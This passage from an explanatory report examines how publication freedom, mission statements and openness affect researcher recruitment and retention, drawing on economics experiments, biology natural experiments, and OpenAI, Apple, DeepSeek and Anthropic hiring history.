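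His evidence on retention comes from company papers that were read more because they happened to appear in the same journal issue as papers by famous authors. Executives at scientific publishers confirmed to him that editorial staff usually fill an issue in order of acceptance. The other papers in an issue therefore have little to do with a paper's quality.

The method, which economists call an instrumental variable, works in steps:

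1. For each company paper, Shvadron took the two most prominent authors of other papers in the same issue. He measured prominence by the h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each.
2. He compared papers from the same journal and year, leaving out special issues, where editors choose papers by topic. Doubling the neighbours' combined h-index went with about 7% more outside research building on the company's paper. He counted papers that cited it, papers that cited those, and one generation more.
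3. He then asked whether the authors of papers that had been lucky in their neighbours were likelier to stay with the company. Scaled up, the estimate implies that twice as much outside research raises the chance of staying ten years from about 25% to 33%.

The sample covers some 156,000 papers from 1,522 companies. The neighbours' prominence was unrelated to that of the company's own authors, as expected if papers are assigned to issues almost at random. Famous authors from randomly chosen other issues made no difference. The neighbours' effect was stronger before readers moved online in the early 2000s, which fits the idea that people found papers by browsing.

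The eight-point gain relies on a good deal of extrapolation, however, because chance never doubled the outside research on a typical paper. Doubling the neighbours' prominence changed that research by 7%, which corresponds to less than one percentage point in retention. The estimate is also about sixteen times as large as the one from a plain comparison of papers with more and less outside research. Shvadron suggests that academics may avoid building on some corporate work, which would make the estimate from a plain comparison too low. Another possible explanation is that a well-placed paper helps its authors in ways that citations don't capture, such as making them better known to their own managers.

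His measure of retention is also indirect. An employee counts as staying if they publish again at least ten years after the paper, so someone who moves to a secret project at the same company counts as having left. Outside interest may therefore have encouraged people to keep publishing as well as to keep their jobs, and the data can't separate the two effects. This is a serious weakness when applying the measure to AI labs, because a lab that restricts publication would appear to lose staff who had stayed.

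Shvadron's hiring results avoid this problem because they use a directory of eminent scientists that records their employers. Doubling the amount of outside research raised the chance that the company later hired such a scientist in a related area from 8% to about 12%. Papers may therefore help attract people as well as keep them, although the directory covers only a small share of hires.

One explanation is that managers use outsiders' reactions to judge work they can't easily assess themselves. Shvadron cites a former member of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, who recalled that promotion there depended for a time on outside recognition of a researcher's work. A lab that stops publishing loses this information and has to find another way to decide whom to promote and which projects to support.

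It is unclear how far this applies to frontier labs, because the main analysis covers only older papers from listed American companies and leaves out conference papers, the main way AI researchers publish. The benefits were larger in young research fields such as AI, but they were also larger where the company held related patents, which is less favourable for AI labs.

### Publishing for investors

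Some companies publish more for reasons unrelated to scientists' wishes. IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* describes a study by Stefano Baruffaldi, Markus Simeth and David Wehrheim of companies that suddenly lost some of the financial analysts covering them when several brokerage houses merged or closed between 2000 and 2010. The mergers and closures had little to do with the companies' research, so they created a natural experiment in how much investors know.

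The affected companies responded by publishing more scientific papers, but did not significantly increase their earnings forecasts or patent filings. Papers also led to more news coverage and more investor searches for the company. Wehrheim compares a peer-reviewed paper to an audited document, because investors who can't judge the science can still trust that experts have checked it.

An increase in the number of papers a company publishes is therefore weak evidence that its research culture has become more open, or that it wants to please recruits. The motive probably matters less to a privately held AI lab, which can show investors its unpublished results in confidence. Companies may also quickly set it aside when competitors start to benefit from their papers. IESE Insight recounts that in 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff to keep findings in-house until products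 had reached the market, because OpenAI had drawn on Google's papers to build ChatGPT.

### From biology salaries to AI pay

Stern's 25% can be applied to AI in two ways, which give very different answers. The average salary in his survey was about $62,000, so a quarter of it was roughly $15,000 a year. Prices have about doubled since then. If publishing is worth a fixed sum to a scientist, an AI researcher with a $1 million offer would give up some $30,000 for it, or 3%. If it is worth a fixed share of pay, the same researcher would give up $250,000, or $140,000 using Stern's estimate for non-academic jobs. We can't tell from his data which is right, because none of his biologists earned anything like an AI salary.

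Current pay figures don't settle the question either. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), which covers AI researchers in the United States, reports that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. This doesn't show that publishing costs them nothing, just as the two biologists' equal salaries didn't, because a secretive lab might have offered them more.

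The form of pay has also changed. Stern measured starting salary but recorded only whether an offer included stock options, not their value. At an AI company, shares can be worth more than the salary, and two people with the same offer may value the shares very differently.

AI employers differ in more than whether they let researchers publish. A biologist could find adequate equipment at most of the places that made offers, but an AI researcher who chooses a university over a frontier lab gains the freedom to publish and loses most of the computing power, so the salary difference reflects both. Mission is also hard to separate from the freedom to publish. OpenAI promised both openness and a purpose when it made its early salary offers, so a recruit's decision to accept less money doesn't show which of the two mattered to them.

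The direction of Stern's result probably carries over to AI labs, because some AI researchers care a great deal about publishing, and a closed lab that wants them must offer something in return. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, since a third of industry-bound PhDs asked for nothing and safety-minded researchers may even prefer some restrictions. The discount could be close to zero at one lab and large at another. To measure it, someone would have to repeat Stern's survey with AI researchers who hold offers from several companies at once, and record the shares and computing power that come with each offer. The most useful cases would be offers from two frontier labs with similar resources but different publication rules.

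## Experiments outside AI on mission, openness and freedom

No one has randomly assigned research cultures to AI labs, so the best causal evidence comes from other kinds of work. Economists and management scholars have varied what applicants hear about an employer, or studied events that suddenly changed whom people worked for or what they could freely use. When people could choose whether to apply, the results may partly reflect who applied.

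### Advertising a social purpose

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry firm and advertised for staff in American cities. They randomly quoted each person who enquired a wage of $11 or $15 an hour, and told some, also at random, that the firm worked for charities helping underprivileged children. Mentioning the charity work raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as the higher wage did.

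The people the message attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes, though they valued their free time more, so long hours would cost the firm more. Hedblom and colleagues used an economic model to separate the message's effect on who applied from its effect on how a given person worked. Those estimates are less certain than the effect on the number of applicants, which follows directly from the random assignment.

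Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured how messages about a company's social responsibility affect the pay workers will accept. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. Of the 434 workers in her sample, 342 read about the company's donations to charity while they waited to hear whether they qualified, and the other 92 did not. Each worker then marked every payment from 0 to 30 cents that they would accept. Burbano drew the actual payment at random, and only workers who had marked that amount could do the job. Someone willing to work for 10 cents had no reason to claim a minimum of 20, because doing so could not raise the payment and would lose them the job if she drew 15.

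Workers who had read the message about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. A gap this large would arise by chance a little less than one time in ten. The message had a much clearer effect on workers who reported perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but with it they asked for only about 1 cent more. If AI researchers behaved the same way, a mission would save a lab the most on pay for its best people. But only about 23 workers in the group without the message reported a perfect rating, so this result needs to be replicated.

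In Burbano's second experiment, which involved larger jobs, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a freelancing site, and 79 people bid. Those who had read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. Some of this gap came from a few very high bids. The difference fell to $33 after excluding the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusting for the bidders' experience and other characteristics. By chance, more of the people who had not seen the message lived in the United States. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have influenced bidders as well.

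Workers may ask for less pay because they share a company's purpose, or because they expect a generous company to treat them well. Burbano surveyed the Mechanical Turk workers who had read about the donations and found more support for the second explanation. Those who took the donations as a sign of a trustworthy employer asked for less, while feeling good about the donations made little difference once she controlled for their other impressions. These are only correlations. But if trust is the reason, a mission can lower the pay demands even of people who don't care about it. In that case, the saving may also disappear once workers have been there long enough to judge the employer for themselves, which they could not do in a one-minute job.

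### Working for the right side or the wrong one

To measure how a mission affects effort, an experimenter has to assign people to employers rather than let them choose. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, did this during the 2012 American presidential election. They surveyed Middlebury College students about their politics and, about two weeks later, began randomly assigning 207 of them to stuff envelopes with campaign letters for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. The letters went to independent voters in Ohio, a swing state, so the work actually helped the candidate. Students were matched if they were assigned to the candidate of the party they favoured, and mismatched otherwise.

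Everyone received $20 for the 15-minute session. Some also earned 50 cents or $1 for each letter they finished. The table shows the average number of letters.

| | $20 only | $20 plus payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Matched students | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Mismatched students | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both kinds of pay, matched students finished 72% more letters than mismatched ones. Payment per letter raised output by 86% among mismatched students but by only 13% among matched ones. This fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which a shared mission partly replaces a bonus. An employer that can measure output can therefore use performance pay to recover much of the effort it loses by hiring people who dislike its mission. This is harder in research, because good ideas can't be counted the way letters can.

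Much of the 72% gap came from the third of mismatched students who finished no letters, compared with one matched student out of 104. Among students who finished at least one letter, matched students averaged 15.8 and mismatched students 13.7. This smaller gap is a better guide to an ordinary workplace, because most employers would soon dismiss someone who refused to work. However, the mismatched students who chose to work may have been unusually diligent.

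The mismatched students were also helping a candidate they opposed. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a researcher who thinks the lab's work is harmful, and such people rarely apply. A more common case is someone who doesn't much care about the mission. Carpenter and Gong approximated such people with students who had kept all of $100 when offered a chance to share it with a campaign. Matched students finished 27% more letters than this group, and mismatched students finished 43% fewer. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because students chose for themselves whether to give.

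Among matched students, those who showed stronger support by giving more to their candidate did not finish more letters. Among mismatched students, each extra $10 given to the preferred candidate was associated with about 5% fewer letters. If the same pattern held at a lab, it would benefit from screening out people who object to its mission, but not from favouring the most fervent applicants. However, stronger support may have had little room to increase output, because the students had already finished about 14 letters in an unpaid practice round for their college.

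Other experiments have found smaller effects where nobody opposed the cause. In two that Carpenter and Gong cite, people doing data entry produced 10 to 20% more when their work benefited a charity of their choice. The employer's own belief in the cause also seems to matter. *What drives motivated agents*, a later laboratory experiment, found that workers responded mostly to working for someone who shared their favoured mission, rather than to the mission itself. If so, a lab whose leaders don't seem to believe in its mission will get less effort from the staff who do.

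### When the leadership changes

A change of leadership can put long-serving employees at odds with their employer. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied this among American federal officials who manage government contracts. They linked personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, which show many officials' party. When a Republican president succeeds a Democratic one, Democratic officials become misaligned with their political leaders and Republican officials become aligned. Comparing the same official under presidents of both parties therefore removes any lasting difference in ability between the two groups.

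Contracts ran further over budget and finished later when the official in charge was misaligned. In a 2021 version of the study, Spenkuch and colleagues estimated that cost overruns under misaligned officials were 8% larger than the average overrun. If the average contract ran $100,000 over budget, one under a misaligned official would run about $108,000 over. The effect is small, but the study covered experienced professionals doing their normal jobs, so it is more relevant to AI labs than an experiment with a 15-minute task.

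Spenkuch and colleagues attribute the effect to morale, meaning that misaligned officials are less motivated to pursue the organisation's goals. Political leaders who trust an official less may also give them less support, which could look much the same in contract records. Departures are an unlikely explanation. Political appointees changed with each president, but the researchers found no such pattern among career civil servants, so many officials stayed on under leaders they disagreed with.

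AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than most civil servants, so a lab that changes its mission would probably lose more of the people who object. Those who stay for their shares or the computing power would be in much the same position as the civil servants. But civil servants expect a change of president every few years, while a researcher who joined for a particular purpose may see a new one as a broken promise, so the loss of motivation could be larger than among civil servants.

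### When doing good excuses bad behaviour

A social purpose can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and varied whether the firm presented itself as socially responsible. When it did, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. This is a relative increase, such as from 20 workers in 100 to about 25.

List and Momeni explain the result by moral licensing, the tendency to allow oneself a lapse after doing something good. A person who has just given to charity can cheat a little and still feel decent. Workers can feel they have done good merely by working for an employer that gives to charity, and may then cheat that employer.

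Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that cheating on a transcription job rose by 25% when the employer moved 5% of the wage to social causes, and by 53% when it moved 29%. A mission-driven lab that pays below the market rate resembles this arrangement. But these workers received both a social message and less money, so some may have cheated because they felt underpaid.

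Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk for a job designed to reveal whether they would lie to their employer. Workers lied less when the employer was socially responsible, and this reduced lying about as much as asking them to sign an honour code. In a separate survey of full-time American workers, people seemed to feel worse about misbehaving towards an employer that did good.

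The two studies may conflict because their workers gave credit for the good deed to different people. Workers who see the donation as their employer's generosity may feel that they owe the employer honesty, while those who see it as partly their own may feel that they've earned some leeway. Chicago Booth's account supports this, since it ties licensing to workers' feeling that their own good behaviour benefits a charity. No experiment has yet settled the matter, and small differences between the tasks could also explain the results.

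Researchers at an AI lab with a grand mission are likely to see the lab's good works as their own. If they feel they are protecting humanity, moral licensing might make them careless about ordinary duties, such as reporting an experiment that failed. This is speculation, and researchers, unlike anonymous online workers, have a professional reputation to lose.

The findings on misbehaviour are compatible with those of Hedblom and colleagues. A message can attract better applicants and still make each of them somewhat more likely to misbehave. A manager would see only the combined result, and could conclude that the mission had no effect when it had changed both who joined and how they behaved.

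### Opening up mice and genes

The best evidence on openness comes from biology, and most of it concerns the people who use a discovery rather than those who made it. In the 1980s and 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two important types of genetically engineered mouse: the OncoMouse, which is prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's terms gave it a claim on later discoveries made with the mice, and many academics objected. In 1998 and 1999, the company signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that let academics use the mice much more freely.

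Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues used these agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). Each engineered mouse first appeared in a scientific paper, so they tracked later research with it by counting the papers that cited the original. They then used difference-in-differences to compare DuPont's mice with other laboratory mice that the agreements did not cover.

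Research that built on DuPont's mice increased. Most of the increase came from more varied work, including work by scientists and institutions new to a given mouse and work on topics that earlier users had not pursued. The finding supports the model by Aghion and colleagues, which predicts that some new lines of research far from a product will go unexplored under private control. However, citations are an imperfect measure. Scientists who had quietly used a mouse without permission might have become more willing to publish after 1999, which would raise the count without any change in the research.

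*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) found similar harm from restricting access to genetic data. Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. It restricted how others could use its data and charged companies for access. The public project later sequenced the same genes and released the data to everyone, which ended Celera's control by 2003. Williams compared genes Celera had controlled with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research on its genes, and the development of diagnostic tests based on them, by about 20 to 30%.

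The public project might have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with the less interesting ones. To check this, Williams also followed individual genes over time to see whether research on them increased after they became public, and the results supported the same conclusion. The shortfall in research on Celera's genes outlasted the restrictions, which had applied for only about two years. This may be because scientists who start with an open gene learn enough about it to make further work on it more attractive than starting on a new one.

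Legal protection doesn't always have this effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research. The results may differ because a patent has to describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera restricted the data itself. An AI lab that keeps a training method secret is more like Celera than like a patent holder.

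None of these studies shows whether Celera or DuPont would have done better science by being more open. Celera might not have sequenced the genes without the prospect of selling access. Shvadron finds that companies keep more of their researchers when outsiders build on their papers. That comes closer to showing a benefit for the company itself, but it concerns retention, not the quality of the research.

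### Freedom to fail

Freedom inside a research organisation also depends on what happens to people whose ideas don't work. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity, supports people rather than projects. Its appointments last five years, the first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their support get time to wind down. NIH grants usually run for three to five years and pay for a defined project, and a scientist whose project goes badly will find it hard to get another grant.

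The institute chooses scientists it expects to do well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would mean attributing the effects of selection to the institute's rules. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 of its investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records made them look like people the institute would choose. They then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

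The investigators' output rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and their number of papers among the most cited 1% rose by 96%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. These failures therefore remained about the same share of their papers, while the share in the top 1% rose by about two-fifths. Changes in the subjects of their papers suggested that they were exploring new lines of work.

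This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The institute interviews candidates and may notice promise that publication records don't show, so some of its scientists might have flourished anyway. It also pays generously, and its prestige could bring citations and good students. The results therefore combine the effects of money, status, time and tolerance of failure, with no way to tell how much each contributed.

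An AI lab considering the same policy would need to look at the whole range of results, because the policy's main benefit is in a few exceptional papers. A manager who judged free researchers by their typical paper, or by the number of disappointing ones, could conclude that the policy was useless or even harmful. A small team might not produce any exceptional papers during a short trial.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

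The effects of a mission on effort are the hardest findings to apply to AI research. Stuffing envelopes and transcribing text require persistence, while research depends more on judgement about what to try. A committed researcher may work longer hours on a poor idea or be slow to accept a result that makes the mission look misguided, and none of these experiments could detect that. They also ended within minutes or days, except for the study of federal officials, which measured how well they managed contracts rather than discovery.

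Pay in these experiments was so low that the wage effects are hard to extrapolate to AI researchers. In Burbano's first experiment the average saving was less than 2 cents. Her freelancers gave up more, but most AI researchers who choose between a mission and money are weighing far more than $60. Someone deciding whether to give up $200,000 a year will think more carefully, and will probably look for better evidence of the employer's sincerity than a paragraph in a job advert.

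These experiments are a safer guide to recruitment, because applicants read about a lab's mission before they have any experience of the job, much as participants read the messages in the experiments. A stated purpose plausibly increases the number of applicants and attracts some good people who would not otherwise have applied. AI labs could test this cheaply by varying the wording of their own adverts. The result would still depend on the mission. Nearly everyone approves of helping underprivileged children, but many researchers dispute what labs say about AI's dangers, and a contested purpose can put off good applicants as well as attract them.

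The biology studies cover several years of real research, but biology moves more slowly than AI. Two years of restrictions on a gene were long enough for scientists to gain experience with other genes. In AI, a competing lab may rediscover a withheld method within months, so secrecy could do less lasting damage. But a few months is a long time in AI, and outsiders who miss one generation of methods may never catch up. Access may also help them less than it helped the biologists. A university lab could breed more mice from an engineered mouse it received, but it usually can't afford to repeat a large training run, even if it has the details.

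Computing power also complicates the comparison with the Howard Hughes institute, which gave its scientists money for experiments as well as permission to choose them. To offer the same freedom, an AI lab would have to guarantee its researchers computing power. A lab could adopt the institute's tolerance of failure without copying its five-year timetable, which spans many generations of AI models.

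The risks are also different in AI. When a biologist's risky project fails, the main loss is usually time and grant money. A failed training run can cost far more, and some successes may be dangerous to publish. Azoulay and colleagues counted a highly cited paper as a success whatever it led to. A lab worried about misuse would also have to consider what dangerous discoveries its freest researchers might make, and whether it could keep those discoveries private without losing the people who made them.

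## What lab founders wrote about openness and mission when hiring

Before OpenAI opened, its founders planned how to handle dangerous discoveries. In November 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk proposing that the lab require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, became the new non-profit's main early donor. When the founders announced OpenAI three weeks later, they promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish and did not mention the approval rule.

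The founders' emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its original purpose. That March, OpenAI published a few in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), and in December it added more in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Musk's lawyers filed others with the court. The emails show what the founders thought would attract researchers, which may differ from what did. Managers wrote many of them to a donor they wanted to keep, and none are from people who turned OpenAI down.

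The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody asked it to decide whether the mission had helped OpenAI recruit. OpenAI had also argued that Musk weakened his own case by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, but the jurors never reached that argument, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

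### Writing the launch announcement

Greg Brockman, the co-founder who drafted OpenAI's announcement, told Musk in November 2015 that it mostly needed to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that wanted humanity to win rather than any one company, and he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution.

Musk also wanted recruits to believe that the lab could afford to compete. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because the smaller sum would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. The non-profit raised far less than $1 billion. OpenAI later put the total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

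On December 8 Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs and said the "whole point" of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In the draft he admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. Altman kept both points in his revision. OpenAI published the announcement on December 11, the same day Altman was arranging to raise the pay. In the published version, the founders had replaced the remark about pay with a warning that the work was difficult.

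### Sharing everything, for a while

In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought giving AI technology away could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had hired from Google to lead its research, replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

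OpenAI quoted this exchange in its March 2024 post to show that Musk had accepted secrecy. It ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment and put the full email in a footnote. Two years later, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of quoting selectively. His lawyers had cited a 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to be "essentially" philanthropic, but had left out that he was describing its conversion into a company. Both sides released documents to win a lawsuit, so an email about hiring that helped neither side could easily have stayed private.

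Sutskever's remark is the most direct evidence that a lab's leaders saw openness as a way to recruit. But it is an aside in an email about safety, and he gave no example of a recruit who had cared about openness. His reasoning resembles the bargain described by Gans and colleagues, in which a firm lets its scientists publish as long as they value publishing more than disclosure costs the firm. Sutskever expected disclosure to become more harmful as the technology became more powerful.

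Researchers who joined an open lab risked it later ceasing to share its research. The founders partly disclosed this risk. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired*, with Musk's approval, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, because some technology could be dangerous to share. He did not mention recruitment as a reason.

### Low pay that didn't stay low

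On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He believed his recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but suggested giving each of them another $100,000 to $200,000 a year to show the lab would look after them. OpenAI had offered the founding team salaries of $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised those salaries by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

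Brockman described the pay policy to Musk in February 2016 and listed what some researchers could earn elsewhere. The table compares those figures for four researchers with the terms OpenAI had given or was considering. Brockman gave only the first names of John and Wojciech, evidently the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms in February 2016 | What happened |
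|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 in all, from DeepMind | $275,000 salary and 0.25% of YC's stock | Joined at the launch |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer from Facebook's AI lab | The same | Joined at the launch |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus | Stayed at Facebook |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 and $600,000 in stock, at Google | The founding team's terms | Joined in 2016, and was back at Google by January 2018 |

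The cost of joining OpenAI therefore varied widely. Schulman's raised salary was higher than DeepMind's offer, though he thought he could easily get DeepMind up to $300,000. Zaremba appears to have given up a great deal, if Facebook would have honoured its verbal offer. Tulloch would have lost $500,000 a year, more than 60% of his pay. The YC stock is hard to value. At the rate Brockman used for bonuses, a 0.25% stake was worth about $260,000, but nobody could expect to sell it for eight years.

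Brockman reported that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. He asked Musk whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept less money. Musk did not want to risk losing good people. He replied, "Let's go higher," and warned that otherwise OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

OpenAI's tax return suggests it did go higher, at least for its stars. In 2016 it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million and Goodfellow more than $800,000, even though Goodfellow only started in March. He had been earning about $765,000 a year at Google, so he probably took no pay cut.

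These cases are too few to show how much OpenAI's mission was worth to recruits, who were also choosing to work with one another and with Musk. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Brockman whether he had used Musk to attract talent. Brockman called Musk "very polarizing" and said that Musk had attracted some candidates and put off others. In a November 2015 text message, Sutskever worried that work would become very stressful with Musk paying for it, but he still left Google for OpenAI.

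### The "moral high ground"

In early 2016 Sutskever thought good researchers mattered more than large computing clusters. By June 2017 he had concluded that progress depended mainly on the size and speed of experiments, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many specialised chips within two months. A non-profit's purpose could help it recruit people but wouldn't raise enough money for that much hardware, so the founders began to discuss turning OpenAI into a company.

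The founders worried about how this would look. In a call that September, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". That month Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a company three months later "then it was a lie".

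The talks with Musk failed, and in January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman replied that the lab's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should:

- try its best to remain a non-profit
- put increasing effort into safety
- give governments advice they could trust
- have a reputation for providing a public good to the research community, and keep other labs "honest and open" by its example.

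In the same email Brockman wrote that OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers, two years after it had publicly promised to do so. Musk had seen a chart showing Google far ahead in papers accepted at a leading conference, and Brockman was explaining why OpenAI didn't try to maximise that number. He may have meant only that the lab didn't reward papers for their own sake. But by then OpenAI's founders wanted to be seen as open and put little weight on papers, the usual evidence of openness, so a recruit could not have judged the lab's publication freedom from its reputation.

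Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). This could mean that its culture was so attractive that only higher pay could draw people away, or that the mission wasn't enough to keep people whom rivals wanted. Brockman was defending his management to a dissatisfied donor, who would have preferred the first explanation.

Openness also had a strategic drawback. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had since moved to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that rivals could quickly copy any advance OpenAI published. He argued that if the lab couldn't compete with Google, its open research might just help Google "for free".

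Staff opinion seems to have limited what the founders could do. When Altman considered raising money by selling a digital currency, he told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns and that getting the staff's support was important. The founders dropped the idea the same month, though Musk's opposition may have mattered more. OpenAI later wrote that its team also didn't want to work at Tesla, Musk's preferred solution.

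In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that was controlled by the non-profit and capped investors' and employees' returns. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, one purpose of the new structure was to "attract employees with startup-like equity". Staff had to sign an agreement that the mission came before their financial stake. Altman had described a similar arrangement in May 2015, in his first email to Musk about the project. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and its staff would earn what a successful start-up pays.

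### Apple and DeepSeek

In the February 2016 email, Brockman described Apple as "a bit desperate". It was offering AI researchers $550,000 in cash, and he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple was famously secretive and did not let its AI staff publish. In December 2016, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Apple had recently hired to direct its AI research, announced at the field's main conference that Apple's researchers could now publish. The company's first paper came out the same month.

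This sequence fits the idea that Apple tried money first and then found that it had to offer publication as well. Salakhutdinov had accepted the job before the announcement, although he may have made publishing a condition. Brockman was recruiting against Apple, so his opinion of the people it hired is weak evidence. The change of policy is better evidence than an executive's praise of openness, because Apple gave up some of its secrecy. But it shows only that Apple's managers expected a benefit. The first paper, on making artificial training images look more realistic, probably revealed little about future products, and Ahmed found that companies under pressure to recruit tend to publish this kind of less valuable work.

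Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, gave his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that secrecy protects a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned together. Publishing papers and releasing models "do not cost us anything", he added, and technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He also said that openness gives a company a "cultural attraction".

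The meaning of this last phrase is uncertain. MR Online translated it as saying that openness "attracts talent", but UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* has "cultural appeal", and Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* has "soft power". Liang may have meant DeepSeek's reputation in general. His remark about accomplishment is clearer evidence that he expected openness to please his employees. When he spoke directly about what attracts the best talent, he named the world's hardest problems.

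If a lab really loses nothing by publishing, even a small benefit in recruitment is enough to justify it. DeepSeek was unusual in 2024 in having no outside investors and not trying to build consumer products. Liang said that most of the team behind its V2 model were recent graduates or doctoral students. People that early in their careers need published work to become known, so openness may have appealed to them more than to established researchers.

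DeepSeek offers freedoms besides publishing. Liang said in 2026 that he gives staff no targets and hopes to leave half their time free for whatever they want to do (Fortune, 2026). He described the company as driven by a vision that nobody has written down. A recruit might value any of these more than the chance to publish.

### Anthropic's refusal to match Meta

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told all his staff in a message that the company would not abandon its pay principles to match such offers. He said on a podcast that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had happened to pick their name. According to The Decoder, he also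 feared that panicked counteroffers would destroy the company's culture. He said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which no one could buy.

A lab can also have a financial reason to treat employees alike. Suppose it employs 500 engineers at $500,000 a year, and a rival offers one of them ten times as much. Matching the offer would add $4.5 million a year to the payroll. If the other 499 then demanded the same pay, the increase would be $2.25 billion a year, so even a lab that cared nothing about its mission might refuse to match. OpenAI also treated its founding team alike in 2015, but it did so by giving everyone a raise, which it could afford because the team was small.

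Amodei was also speaking in public, where potential recruits could hear him. He said that some employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". But Jackson (2025) noted in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that at least two engineers had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. In February 2026, according to Fortune, Amodei said that he spends a third or more of his time on keeping Anthropic's culture good, which suggests that he meant what he said about culture.

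Besley and Ghatak's model implies that a mission-driven lab should raise its pay when rivals do, but still offer less than them. Anthropic's refusal to do so seems to contradict this, unless the prospect of its shares gaining value substituted for a raise. Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion when Amodei spoke, and by the time it filed confidentially to go public in 2026, investors had valued it at $965 billion. An employee whose shares were worth $2 million at the first valuation would have had about $11 million at the second, ignoring any dilution from new shares. Employees could not be sure of that gain in 2025, but the hope of it was a reason to stay. Refusals of Meta's offers by new employees with few shares would be stronger evidence of commitment, but Amodei did not say who had turned Meta down or what they would have lost by leaving.

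## Staff movement and retention at the leading AI labs

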